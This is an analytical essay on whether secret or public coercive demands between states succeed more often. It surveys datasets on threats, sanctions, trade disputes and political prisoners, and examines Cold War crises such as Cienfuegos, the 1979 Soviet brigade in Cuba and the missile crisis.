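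Intelligence agencies can watch from a distance without giving the target's leader away, but they can miss a great deal. American officials had signs of cooperation between Syria and North Korean nuclear organisations from 2001. By 2005 they had indications of a joint project in the right region, and satellite images then showed a large building there. They couldn't tell what it was, because Syria had hidden its shape behind thin walls and a false roof. They could conclude that it was a reactor only after they obtained photographs taken inside in the spring of 2007, when it was nearly finished.

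Satellites were more useful after the strike. Syria cleared the site at night and under tarpaulins, but American intelligence followed the work and recognised parts of the reactor as the demolition uncovered them. A coercer could similarly watch a target dismantle a secret building without the target's citizens noticing. It is much harder to confirm that scientists have stopped designing something. The official who said that Iran had halted its warhead work added that the Americans did not know where the programme stood by 2008.

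Private inspection should be a compromise between spying and a public inspectorate, and President Kennedy tried it with Israel. In 1963 he pressed Israel to accept regular American inspections, which diplomats called "visits", of its nuclear complex at Dimona. According to *Kennedy, Ben-Gurion and Dimona* (Cohen and Burr, 2019), the dispute was invisible to both publics, and only a few senior officials on each side knew how serious it was. In July, Kennedy sent the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, a letter that amounted to an ultimatum, and the National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* describes its specific demands about how the visits should work. Kennedy also agreed not to share the results with President Nasser of Egypt for the time being, according to a letter in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*.

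The arrangement was discreet, but the inspections were poor. Cohen and Burr report in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* that Israel had already given American scientists stage-managed tours in 1961 and 1962. A later Haaretz article on the visits of the early and mid-1960s concludes that the Americans misjudged the project. A host can control what a few private visitors see, and the visitors can't object publicly without exposing the arrangement. Private inspection is therefore likely to work only if the two governments agree beforehand on details such as which rooms the inspectors may enter and how much notice they must give.

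Yoder and Spaniel's point about communication also applies to cheating, because a target's leader who secretly restarts a project has to involve people whom foreign spies may overhear. A government that is bad at keeping secrets is therefore easier to trust to keep a promise, but it is also more likely to leak the deal.

Governments now find it harder to hide covert programmes, and Winter-Levy lists commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators among the reasons. British officials reportedly learned some of the research group Bellingcat's findings about Russian agents only shortly before the public did. If journalists can buy pictures of a closed facility, the coercer may no longer be able to check a concession without the target's citizens finding out about it too.

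Carson expects governments to rely more on "open secrecy", in which they refuse to acknowledge what everybody can see. It is unclear how much this would protect a leader who had given in. *Denying the Obvious* cites a survey experiment by Pischedda and Cheon on attacks whose source was easy to identify. People in the target country were about equally inclined to escalate whether the attacker admitted responsibility or denied it. Assad's denials were easier to sustain because most Syrians had no evidence that he was lying.

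## What the datasets and comparative studies show

It is hard to find out whether quiet demands succeed more often than public ones, because the secrecy that protects a leader who gives in also hides the concession from scholars. The main datasets on military coercion don't compare the two. Studies of sanctions, trade disputes and political prisoners come closer to doing so, because researchers in those fields can sometimes see what governments did in private.

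### A list of 210 threats

Sechser compiled the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which contains 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each one, a state explicitly demanded that another state change something material, and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser left out threats made during a war and threats against rebels and terrorists. Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210, or 41.4 percent.

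Targets complied with 50 percent of threats (81 of 162) when the coercer mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, compared with 12.5 percent (6 of 48) when it did neither. This seems at first to count against the idea that secrecy helps a target back down, since citizens who see a foreign army mobilising can guess that their government is under pressure.

But a coercer has no reason to mobilise if the target gives in at once. Sechser built his list partly from two older datasets of disputes and crises, and he warns that these may omit threats that brought immediate compliance. Most such threats would belong in the group without a show of force. If 36 were missing from that group (fewer than one every two years), its true success rate would be 42 out of 84, or 50 percent, and the difference would disappear. The older datasets may also omit threats that the target ignored, and adding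 those would lower the rate again.

None of the dataset's 11 variables records whether the demand was secret. Sechser found contemporary news reports, in the *New York Times* for example, for more than 90 percent of his cases. The remaining cases, fewer than 21, are too few to give a precise success rate for secret demands, even if all of them were secret. A rate based on 21 cases has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points in either direction. News coverage is also a poor guide to secrecy. Reporters covered the Cuban missile crisis every day without learning what Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin, and they may have ignored minor disputes in which both governments spoke openly.

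The dataset does allow an indirect test of publicity. If Fearon was right about audience costs, democracies should succeed more often than other states. Democratic coercers succeeded 40.0 percent of the time and other coercers 42.1 percent. Earlier studies had found that democracies did better, but Downes and Sechser's *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) found few successful democratic threats in the datasets behind those studies. Those datasets include many incidents in which nobody demanded anything, such as airspace violations and exchanges of fire between border guards. Only 124 of the 1,881 disputes in one of them, and 117 of the 435 crises in the other, match a threat on Sechser's list.

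This result weakens the case for public threats but does less to support secret ones. Autocrats can face audience costs too, as Weeks argued, so democracies and other states may differ less than the test assumes. Because newspapers reported nearly all of these threats, the test mostly compares democracies' public threats with those of other states.

### How missing cases distort a comparison

Suppose researchers added a variable for secrecy to a dataset like this one. Their results would still depend on which secret demands they had managed to find. Imagine 100 public demands and 100 secret ones, with 40 successes in each group, so that secrecy makes no difference. The researchers find all the public demands but only some of the secret ones:

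| What is missing | Secret successes found | Secret failures found | Apparent success rate of secret demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 40 percent |
| Mainly quiet successes | 10 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 25 percent |
| Mainly quiet failures | 20 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 77 percent |

Successful demands are missing from the record when both governments keep the secret, because outsiders see only a change of policy and a cover story. Some failures are missing too, because secrecy lets a bluffing coercer drop the matter. A failure is easier to find if the coercer carries out its threat, since historians will then look for the cause of the attack. Officials may also be more willing to describe a quiet success in their memoirs than a failed bluff.

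The size of the distortion depends on how much easier one kind of case is to find. If researchers find a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, then

recorded odds of success = true odds × (a / b).

Suppose 40 percent of the secret demands on record succeeded. If researchers are twice as likely to find a failure as a success, the true success rate is 57 percent. If they are twice as likely to find a success, it is 25 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely researchers are to find successful secret demands relative to failed ones, so a recorded rate of 40 percent is consistent with either true rate.

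Gill and Spirling (2014), in *Dimensions of Diplomacy*, write that researchers studying secret diplomacy usually have to choose between a few cases that may be unrepresentative and a larger set of documents that governments have censored. Gill and Spirling tried to avoid both problems by analysing about 163,000 American diplomatic cables from 2005 to 2010 that WikiLeaks had published. Because the leak was unauthorised, no official had first removed the embarrassing cables.

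About three in five of the cables were confidential or secret. When Gill and Spirling compared them with unclassified cables on the same subjects, the main difference was that the restricted ones reported meetings with foreign officials. Diplomats seem to keep such conversations confidential routinely, whatever they discuss. A researcher looking for secret demands would therefore have to pick them out from a great deal of ordinary business. The collection also contains no Top Secret cables, and a serious ultimatum might well be in one of those.

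Scholars can also make the opposite mistake of counting a secret threat that never reached its target. In her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that American threats worked better during the Cold War, when using force was more costly for the United States. She counted 55 percent of 11 Cold War cases as successes, compared with 25 percent of eight later ones. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* disputed three of the Cold War successes, and without them the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent.

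One of the three was a secret nuclear threat that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made to China in 1953. Dulles spoke to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, apparently hoping he would pass the threat on, but Nehru denied doing so. In a sample of 11, this doubtful message accounts for nine percentage points of the success rate.

### Why the hardest disputes become public

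Even a complete list of threats would be misleading if governments made different kinds of threats in different kinds of disputes. In Sechser's dataset, coercers that spent more than the target on their armed forces succeeded 36 percent of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 60 percent. Goliath's curse is one possible explanation for this pattern, and selection is another. The pattern alone doesn't show that a coercer would succeed more often if it cut its defence budget.

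Downes and Glaser explain in *Compelling with the Bomb* that governments consider the other side's strength when deciding whether to enter a dispute and whether to stay in it. A target that still refuses a much stronger coercer probably cares a great deal about the issue. Targets that cared less have already given in, perhaps before any explicit threat. Because of this selection, the coercer's strength no longer predicts who will win the disputes that remain.

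Downes and Glaser make an exception for threats that take the target by surprise. A target that did not expect a nuclear threat, for instance, could not have allowed for it when it entered the dispute, so the balance of power can still affect its response. A secret demand made at the start of a dispute may be similar. If such demands often succeed, that could be because they come before the less committed targets have dropped out.

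Selection can therefore make secrecy look effective when it isn't. Dafoe and colleagues noted that governments often make demands in private first. Suppose a coercer has 100 disputes. In half of them, the target cares little about the issue and would give in to either a private or a public demand 80 percent of the time. In the other half, it cares a lot and would give in to either kind 20 percent of the time.

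The coercer tries a secret demand in all 100 disputes and wins 50. It then goes public in the remaining 50, where 40 of the targets care a lot, and wins 16. Secret demands succeed 50 percent of the time and public ones only 32 percent, even though publicity has no effect on any target.

In *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, Glick-Unterman (2020) found signs of a similar process in American policy. Glick-Unterman used more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every compellent mobilisation and verbal threat by a US president since 1970. Beyond a certain point, targets gave in less often as signals became costlier, although costlier signals are supposed to work better.

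Case studies of the periods before the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq suggest a reason. By the time a president sent the costliest signals, the target may already have been unlikely to give in. The president may also have been sending them for other purposes, such as preparing for war or persuading people that force was the last resort. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Sechser's finding about shows of force, since he compared threats made with a show of force to threats made without one. Some display of force could help even if a full mobilisation usually comes too late.

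A public ultimatum may likewise come late in a dispute, after quieter methods have failed, so a low success rate for public demands would not be good evidence that publicity made them fail. But Glick-Unterman's result concerns the cost of a signal, and a signal can be costly without being public, as when a president sends an expensive fleet without announcing his demands.

### Sanctions that never began

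Scholars of economic sanctions recognised the problem of missing successes more than 20 years ago. They had mostly judged sanctions by what happened after governments imposed them, and many had concluded that sanctions rarely worked. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, pointed out that a target which would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to concede before they begin, so most successes should come at the threat stage. Yet in the dataset most researchers used, only 4.4 percent of the cases were threats that the coercer had not carried out.

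The effect on the apparent success rate can be large. Suppose 100 targets are threatened with sanctions, 40 give in at once, and 12 of the remaining 60 give in after the sanctions start. The threats succeeded 52 percent of the time, but a researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20 percent.

Drezner concluded that economic coercion was more useful than most experts believed. His argument makes it more plausible that Sechser's dataset is also missing many quick successes. But a quick success is not necessarily a secret one, because a government can threaten sanctions publicly and still win before it imposes them.

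### Private settlements in trade disputes

Researchers can use World Trade Organization disputes to compare private and public settlements under a single set of rules. A government that accuses another of breaking trade rules must first hold private consultations with it. If these fail, a panel can hear the case and publish a ruling. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* (Kucik and Pelc 2015) reports that 63 percent of disputes never reach a ruling. About half of those end in an agreed settlement, and the complaining government drops the rest. Kucik and Pelc use Kurizaki's reasoning about humiliation to explain why accused governments like to settle early.

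Some successes are invisible even here. In the mid-1990s, Singapore dropped a complaint against Malaysia before any ruling, and other members learned only years later that the two governments had made a deal. Until then, anyone counting outcomes would have thought the complaint had achieved nothing. Hungary and Croatia reported their settlement, but in a single sentence that gave no terms.

Kucik and Pelc studied 242 disputes and followed trade in the disputed products for five years after each dispute ended. They estimated that after a private settlement, the accused country imported about $750,000 a year from the complaining country and $484,000 from each of the other members. They describe this as a 68 percent advantage, though the amounts imply about 55 percent. After a public ruling, the advantage was only 4 percent, too small to rule out chance. According to *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*,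 an entry in FORRT's online register of replications, a later check using the original data and code reproduced six of seven claims.

WTO members are supposed to offer any concession to every other member, but privacy makes it easier to favour the one that complained. Under the earlier trade regime, Japan similarly favoured the United States, which was pressing it to import more beef. It created a category for a type of beef that only the United States exported and kept its barriers on all other beef. A coercer's allies might also object to quiet bargains, because they can't check whether the coercer has benefited at their expense.

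These figures show who gains from a private settlement, but not whether a government wins more by settling privately than by going to a ruling, because the disputes that settle early may be easier ones. These disputes also differ from secret demands because the WTO registers the complaint, so other governments know about the demand. Usually only the terms of the concession stay private.

There is better evidence on whether privacy helps governments to reach agreement at all. Other WTO members can ask to join the consultations as third parties. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found that the odds of an early settlement fall by more than half when they do, and Kucik and Pelc's analysis also links third parties to fewer early settlements. Busch and Reinhardt think the two sides try to look tough in front of the third parties. The argument for secret demands predicts this behaviour, and the finding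 on third parties supports that argument more than any other result from these neighbouring fields.

But other governments may be more likely to join a dispute as third parties when a lot is at stake, and those disputes would be harder to settle anyway. Kucik and Pelc accounted for existing trade in the disputed products, but they did not test whether higher stakes attract more third parties. The audience also consists of foreign trade officials, who can't vote a leader out. If their presence makes governments more stubborn, it is probably because governments care about their reputation abroad, which is a different concern from humiliation at home.

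### A public campaign for twenty prisoners

In 2015 the United States ran a public campaign to free twenty women whom foreign governments had imprisoned for political reasons. In *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, Myrick and Weinstein compared these women with others the State Department had considered for the campaign, and with women imprisoned in the same countries at the same time. Both comparisons suggested that the campaign was highly effective.

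The United States had named the prisoners and their governments had released them, but this is weaker evidence against secrecy than it seems. Myrick and Weinstein interviewed American officials and analysed media coverage, and found little sign that the publicity had worked by shaming foreign governments. It had mainly affected Washington, where human rights had been competing with other American interests in these countries, leaving the bureaucracy deadlocked. Officials who wanted to help the prisoners used the public attention to break the deadlock. American diplomats could then negotiate in private and offer specific inducements for the women's release.

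The campaign therefore combined publicity with private bargaining, a combination that a dataset would miss if it classified each demand as either public or secret. The campaign also points to a disadvantage of secrecy that the four premises leave out. A coercer's own agencies may block a demand or give it little support, and officials who want to press it can't appeal to the public if the demand is secret. A president who firmly controlled his government would have less need for public support.

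Twenty prisoners are a small sample, and releasing one person is usually a much smaller concession for a government than giving up territory or a weapons programme. The United States also offered inducements, so it is hard to tell how much the pressure achieved by itself.

Evidence from China suggests that the effect of publicity depends on its timing. In cases from 1994 to 2017, international publicity made the authorities 70 percent more likely to release a political prisoner early, before sentencing. After sentencing, it had no effect or may have been counterproductive. A government that has not yet sentenced a prisoner can release him without reversing a decision. Similarly, a coercer might do less harm by going public before the target's leader has committed to a position.

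The Chinese government's resistance also seemed aimed more at showing strength to foreigners than to its own citizens. If that is true of other demands, secrecy may help mainly by hiding a concession from other states, which is harder than hiding it from the public.

### A study that could settle the question

Governments are unlikely to choose at random whether to make a demand in secret, so the best practical study would use archives. Researchers would need to start with governments' decisions to make demands, because a study that starts with known crises will miss the demands that never caused one. They would read the records of meetings at which officials discussed putting pressure on another state, and list every demand that followed, including those the target ignored.

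They would then classify each demand by whether the coercer first made it in secret or in public. If a secret demand failed and the coercer went public, they would record the public demand as a second stage of the same dispute, so that failed secret demands didn't lower the success rate of public ones. They would also need the target's archives, because the coercer's files can't show whether the target gave in to the threat or had already decided to change its policy. If there were too much to read, they could train a statistical model to classify most of it, as Katagiri and Min did with their passages about Berlin.

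Finding enough cases would be harder. If public demands succeed 40 percent of the time and secret ones 55 percent, researchers would need about 170 of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is 340 demands, and Sechser found 210 worldwide over 84 years. The study would probably have to cover several governments and include threats to cut aid or impose sanctions.

It would also have to account for why coercers choose secrecy. For example, they may use it mainly when they already expect the target to give in. To help with this problem, researchers could take secret demands that accidentally leaked before the target answered and compare them with similar demands that stayed secret. If targets refused the leaked demands more often, publicity would be the likely cause.

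The leaks would have to be accidental. A target's leader may publish a demand because he has already decided to refuse it, and an official on the coercer's side may leak one to make the talks fail. Researchers would have to exclude both kinds, leaving fewer cases. Many governments also keep their most sensitive papers closed for decades, so researchers could study the Cold War much more thoroughly than recent disputes.

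## Crises in which demands were made quietly or publicly

A single crisis can show what two governments said to each other and sometimes why one of them gave way, but not how often such demands succeed. Four questions apply to every case: was the demand secret, did the target concede, do the target's own records show that its leaders worried about losing face, and what else could explain the result?

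| Case | How the coercer made the demand | Result | Evidence that face mattered | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 1902 | In secret, if at all | Germany accepted arbitration | None from German records | Britain wanted arbitration too |
| Alaska, 1903 | Public claim, private threat | Britain's judge sided with Washington | Anger in Canada | A strong American legal case |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | In public, then a private ultimatum | Open withdrawal | Criticism from Khrushchev's colleagues | Fear of war |
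| American missiles in Turkey, 1962 | In public | Secret promise to withdraw | Kennedy's worry about his allies | The missiles were obsolete |
| Cienfuegos, 1970 | Mostly in private | Partial withdrawal over eight months | Indirect | The base was new and unfinished |
| Soviet Jewish emigration, 1972–75 | In private and in public | Emigration rose, then fell | Moscow disowned a publicised promise | War in the Middle East, limits on credit |
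| Soviet brigade in Cuba, 1979 | In public | Refusal | Mainly in Cuban statements | An old deployment, a weak threat |

The two later Cuban cases make the best comparison because the same rivals argued about Soviet forces in Cuba both times, only nine years apart.

### The submarine base at Cienfuegos

On August 4, 1970, the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov delivered a note to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. In it, Moscow promised to keep to the understanding that had ended the missile crisis and asked Washington to do the same. Under that understanding, the Soviet Union would keep offensive weapons out of Cuba and the United States would not invade. According to American records in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, Nixon had to ask his staff for the exact wording, and they drafted a reply explaining that it was implicit and "never formally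 buttoned down". On August 7 Kissinger privately reaffirmed the understanding.

Within weeks, American spy planes photographed new construction at Cienfuegos, a port on Cuba's southern coast. A Soviet flotilla arrived there on September 9 with a tender, a ship that services submarines. Kissinger (1970), in *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba*, told Nixon that the photographs confirmed a probable submarine base, with moorings, barracks and a soccer field. The soccer field convinced him that the base was Russian, because he thought Cubans rarely played soccer. Haney (1997), in *Soccer Fields and Submarines in Cuba*, points out that he was wrong about the Cubans, but the Soviets were in fact building some kind of naval facility.

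Nixon wanted to say very little in public, but a Pentagon spokesman misunderstood his instructions and gave reporters the details. In an extract from his memoirs published by Time, Kissinger says he then used a press briefing to warn Moscow against establishing a base in Cuba, but left open whether one already existed. Two hours later he told Ambassador Dobrynin in private that the United States considered Cienfuegos a submarine base and that the base could not remain. He also offered a cover story. If the ships left, Washington would treat their visit as a training exercise.

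Newspaper readers therefore knew about the construction and the American objection to a base, but not about the ultimatum. The demand was partly secret, and the press leak came before the private meeting.

On October 6 Dobrynin gave a private assurance that the Soviet Union was not building a base. The Soviet news agency TASS then said the same publicly and called any suggestion of a violation a fabrication. Construction stopped, and the tender left on October 10, but it sailed round the island and was back in Cienfuegos on November 7. It left the Caribbean in January. A second tender arrived in February with a nuclear-powered attack submarine, and another came in May with a cruise-missile submarine. The ships kept leaving as Kissinger continued to protest in private. The Soviets never sent a tender together with a ballistic-missile submarine, the combination that worried Washington most.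 *Confrontation Confidential* (2023), a thesis on the episode, dates the end of the negotiations over tenders to May 1971.

Washington got most of what it wanted, but only after eight months of repeated complaints. The private understanding was vague, so Moscow could retreat without admitting anything and also test what it could still do.

Kissinger wrote that quiet diplomacy gave the Soviets a chance to "withdraw without humiliation", but this is the coercer's opinion of the target's feelings. He also published it in 1979, while President Carter was arguing with Moscow over the brigade, when a story about successful quiet diplomacy made Kissinger look good. A summer 1970 conversation about Soviet forces in Egypt is better evidence. Kissinger reported to Nixon that Dobrynin had stressed the "cosmetic importance" to Moscow of making any withdrawal a mutual obligation. When Kissinger pointed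 out that the United States had no such forces there to remove, Dobrynin replied, "Then it is better for you." Moscow evidently cared how a withdrawal looked, at least to other states.

Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt had a very different theory about Cienfuegos. In *Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff*, he speculated that some people in Moscow had expected the Americans to force a retreat and had wanted one, because it would help them argue for a larger military budget, though he admitted he couldn't prove this. He also suggested that Washington's silence about earlier Soviet bomber flights to Cuba might have made Moscow think it would tolerate a base before the November elections, in which case that silence had helped cause the problem that quiet diplomacy then had to solve.

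### The brigade that stayed

In July 1979 an American intelligence review concluded that the Soviet Union had a brigade of 2,000 to 3,000 combat troops in Cuba. The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America* describes how the Carter administration began telling members of Congress in late August, after rumours started to spread. Senator Frank Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, publicly demanded that the troops leave. On September 7 Carter told reporters that "this status quo is not acceptable".

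Secretary of State Cyrus Vance then met Dobrynin five times and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, twice. These talks were private, but Washington's demand was already public knowledge. The Soviets refused to withdraw the brigade and insisted that it was there to train Cubans. On October 1 Carter announced more surveillance flights and military exercises. The closest thing to a Soviet concession was a set of statements that he took to mean the brigade would not grow.

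Some of the target's own records are available for this case. The Cold War International History Project's *US-Cuban Relations and the Cold War, 1976-81* includes minutes of a September 27 meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, dismissed the brigade as a story the Americans had "dreamed up". The Politburo approved a letter that complained of an "openly hostile" campaign, advised Carter to drop the matter, and said the training centre had existed for more than 17 years. The letter also claimed that Vance had told Gromyko that the Soviet Union had not broken the 1962 agreement.

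The minutes record irritation at the publicity, but no discussion of whether a withdrawal would humiliate the Soviet leaders. The Cubans talked about appearances more openly. On September 1, six days before Carter's statement, Raúl Castro told the Soviet ambassador that the two countries should acknowledge the unit. He argued that if they denied it existed, the Americans might conclude that Cuba and the Soviet Union had given up their right to have it. Cuba was about to host a summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that claimed independence from both superpowers. Fidel Castro later complained that Washington had wanted to portray his country as a Soviet military base just as the summit's guests were arriving.

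In May 1980 Castro told the East German leader, Erich Honecker, that he would rather have called the unit a brigade. The Soviets had chosen "study center" to avoid further trouble while the US Senate considered SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear arms. They were willing to change the label for the sake of the treaty, but not to send the troops home.

### Was publicity the difference?

Moscow gave way when Washington made its demand mostly in private and refused when Carter objected publicly, which fits the argument that secrecy helps a coerced state back down. But several other differences between the two crises would have made the brigade harder to remove even if Carter had objected privately.

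The base at Cienfuegos was new, and the Americans discovered it only weeks after Moscow had reaffirmed the 1962 understanding on Cuba. The Soviet brigade had been in Cuba since at least 1976, according to American intelligence, or since 1962, according to Castro. The 1962 understanding had not mentioned the brigade. To the Soviets, Carter was objecting to something that earlier presidents had accepted. Castro believed that those presidents had known about the brigade and kept quiet.

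The concessions would also have looked different, because a ship can sail away after what both sides call a visit, but troops with tanks are hard to withdraw unnoticed. As Castro told Honecker, "One can hide a pen, but not an entire brigade". Even if the demand had been secret, Moscow would have needed to explain the withdrawal publicly.

Moscow also had to consider its ally Castro, who said he had strongly resisted a total Soviet withdrawal after the missile crisis and had managed to keep this one brigade. The Politburo planned to clear its reply to Carter with him before sending it. If the Soviets had given up the brigade under American pressure, he could have accused them of abandoning him twice.

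Finally, Carter threatened very little. He told Americans that the brigade posed no direct threat to them, so a threat to use force would have been hard to believe. The main punishment available was the loss of SALT II, a treaty Carter wanted as much as Brezhnev did. In 1970, by contrast, Kissinger had spoken of "other measures", and Nixon had approved moving a destroyer closer to Cienfuegos.

The changing military balance may explain some of this. In a 1977 study, the Congressional Research Service predicted that by the end of the decade the Soviet Union would have nearly 4,600 warheads on its land-based missiles, more than twice the American number. Sonnenfeldt had warned in 1970 that Soviet arms growth could leave Washington with no options between "concession and cataclysm" by 1976. But the United States still had better submarines and was much stronger in the Caribbean. The balance is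 a weaker explanation than the brigade's age and the lack of a threat.

Carter's administration had also made quiet demands of Cuba, without success. At closed meetings in 1978, American officials asked the Cubans to start withdrawing their troops from Angola and Ethiopia. In return they offered to consider lifting the ban on sales of medicine and some equipment for the nickel industry. Castro had no public audience, but he still answered that the troops would leave by agreement with the African governments, "and not as the result of pressure exerted by the USA". Secrecy did not make him any readier to yield, though he may have had other reasons for wanting to keep the troops in Africa.

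Publicity did cause one clear problem for Carter in 1979. Once he had called the situation unacceptable, he could not easily accept Moscow's offer to call the brigade a training centre and leave it where it was. If he had raised the matter privately, he could have accepted a promise not to enlarge the unit and presented that as a success.

### The missile crisis had two targets

President Kennedy learned about the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962, and kept the discovery secret for six days. Charles Bohlen, one of his advisers on Soviet affairs, suggested approaching Khrushchev privately before doing anything else. Kennedy decided instead to demand on television that the Soviets withdraw the missiles. Snyder and Borghard note that Kennedy's brother Robert worried that Gromyko would announce the missiles first and lock the Soviets into keeping them. Robert made his private threat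 to Dobrynin only after the demand was public.

Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles publicly, so he needed a good reason to give. Kennedy supplied one by offering assurances against an invasion of Cuba. In his message of October 28, Khrushchev wrote that the motives for helping Cuba in this way had now disappeared. He could claim that the missiles had served their purpose. This explanation didn't satisfy everyone. When his colleagues removed him two years later, a report drafted for the occasion criticised the damage that the crisis had done to Soviet prestige.

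The United States was also a target. On October 27 Khrushchev publicly demanded that it remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's written reply did not mention them, but that evening Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that they would be gone within a few months if Moscow kept the promise secret. The United States removed the missiles by April 1963. The administration could easily explain the removal because the missiles were obsolete and submarines could do their job.

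Kennedy gave in to a public demand by hiding the concession, which complicates the idea that a coercer must make its demand in secret to protect the target's leader. Secrecy about the concession was enough here because the missiles in Turkey were far from Cuba, their withdrawal took months and there was another good reason for it. It also required the coercer's cooperation, which Moscow gave by keeping quiet.

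Kennedy's recorded meetings contain some of the best evidence in any of these cases that a target's leader worried about losing face, though mainly with allies. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that the United States would be "in real trouble" with its NATO partners if it seemed eager to trade away the missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy thought that an ordinary person at home, by contrast, might find the Soviet offer "very reasonable". Secrecy protected Kennedy's reputation as a reliable ally at least as much as it protected him from voters. His approval rating rose from 60 percent before the crisis to 76 percent just after it.

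The secrecy of Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey hurt Khrushchev, because he could not tell the world what he had won. His colleagues knew about the promise, but it did not stop them from removing him from power in 1964.

Fear of war explains much of what Kennedy and Khrushchev did. The United States had far more nuclear weapons and controlled the sea around Cuba, and neither leader wanted to find out what would happen if the other refused. So the crisis can't show that private messages produced the settlement. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel 2023) concludes that public and private signals worked together. Each leader knew the other might bluff in private, but both still found some private messages credible.

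The assurances lasted. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he expected the US promise not to invade Cuba would outlast Kennedy's presidency. The two sides never formalised the promise, partly because Castro would not allow inspections, but it was still in force eight years later under Nixon. Each side could easily see whether the other was keeping its word, since an invasion of Cuba could not be hidden.

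Public humiliation may have contributed to the later Soviet arms build-up. While the Soviet Union was withdrawing its missiles, the Soviet official Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again." Bohlen believed that the retreat accelerated Soviet missile construction. But Sonnenfeldt expected a similar build-up after Cienfuegos, where the retreat was much quieter. A government may rearm because it learned it was too weak to refuse, whether or not anyone saw it give in.

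### Roosevelt's private threats

Kurizaki chose the Alaska boundary dispute to illustrate his model of private threats. The United States and Canada disagreed about where the southern strip of Alaska ended. After gold was discovered in the Klondike in 1896, both wanted the inlets that gave access to the goldfields. Britain still conducted Canada's foreign policy, and in January 1903 it agreed with Washington to let six jurists decide, three from each side.

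The American claim was public, but President Theodore Roosevelt made his threat in private. He wrote, in letters that he expected British ministers to see or hear about, that he would ask Congress for authority to mark the line himself if the tribunal failed to agree. In October the British judge, Lord Alverstone, sided with the three Americans on the main question. The two Canadian members refused to sign the decision.

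British ministers could say that a judge had applied the law, which was a better excuse than any they could have given for surrendering the territory themselves. The tribunal helped protect the government from British voters, who cared little about Alaskan inlets. It did less to protect Britain's standing in Canada, where people cared a great deal about the territory and many believed that Alverstone had sacrificed their country to please Washington.

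It is also unclear how much the threat achieved. The Americans had a strong legal case on the main point, and Alverstone insisted that he had decided on the evidence. Britain had just fought a costly war in South Africa, was increasingly worried about Germany, and wanted good relations with the United States. It might have accepted the same boundary even if Roosevelt had written no letters. A private threat can accompany a respectable public procedure, as it did here, but the dispute is weak evidence that the threat was necessary.

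Roosevelt may never have made his other secret threat. In December 1902 Germany, Britain and Italy blockaded Venezuela to collect unpaid debts. In letters more than a decade later, Roosevelt claimed he had told the German ambassador that Admiral George Dewey would take the American fleet to Venezuela unless Germany accepted arbitration within days. He said that Germany gave in just before the deadline, and that he kept the matter quiet so the Kaiser could save face.

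If Roosevelt's story of a secret ultimatum to Germany is true, it is a nearly perfect example of a successful secret demand. Dewey certainly had a large fleet exercising in the Caribbean in December 1902, and Germany did agree to arbitration that month. But historians have found no contemporary record of the ultimatum in either country's archives. Roosevelt told the story during the First World War, when he was urging Americans to take a harder line against Germany, and his details changed between tellings. His biographer Edmund Morris believed him and thought the gaps in the files were themselves suspicious. Sceptics point out that other pressures could have led Germany to accept arbitration, since Venezuela had already asked for it, Britain favoured it, and the British public disliked the joint operation with Germany.

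Documents would likely be missing whether the demand was kept secret or invented, so Venezuela should not count as a success for secret demands unless better evidence appears.

### Emigration before and after Jackson–Vanik

The dispute over Soviet Jewish emigration lasted for years, so private and public demands can be compared over time. In the early 1970s Nixon and Kissinger raised the subject privately with Moscow. In October 1972 Senator Henry Jackson proposed a law, later called the Jackson–Vanik amendment, that would deny normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The amendment took effect in January 1975.

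| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 13,000 | |
| 1972 | 32,000 | Moscow imposes an exit tax on educated emigrants; Jackson proposes his amendment |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Moscow suspends the tax; war in the Middle East |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Congress passes the amendment in December |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Moscow rejects the trade agreement |
| 1976 | 14,000 | |
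| 1977 | 17,000 | |
| 1978 | 29,000 | |
| 1979 | 51,000 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II; the Soviet Union invades Afghanistan |
| 1980 | 21,000 | |
| 1981 | 9,000 | |
| 1982 | 3,000 | |

Supporters of quiet diplomacy point to the first half of the table. Emigration rose rapidly while Kissinger handled the matter privately, then fell by more than 60 percent between 1973 and 1975, when Congress wrote the demand into law.

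The timing doesn't fit that account very well. Emigration fell by 22,000, but about 14,000 of that drop came in 1974, before the amendment was in force. Jackson's threat had also been public since 1972, and Moscow suspended the exit tax in the spring of 1973, while his proposal was gaining support in Congress. Emigration reached its first peak when Moscow faced a public threat as well as private talks. It reached its highest level of the decade in 1979, when the law had been in force for nearly five years.

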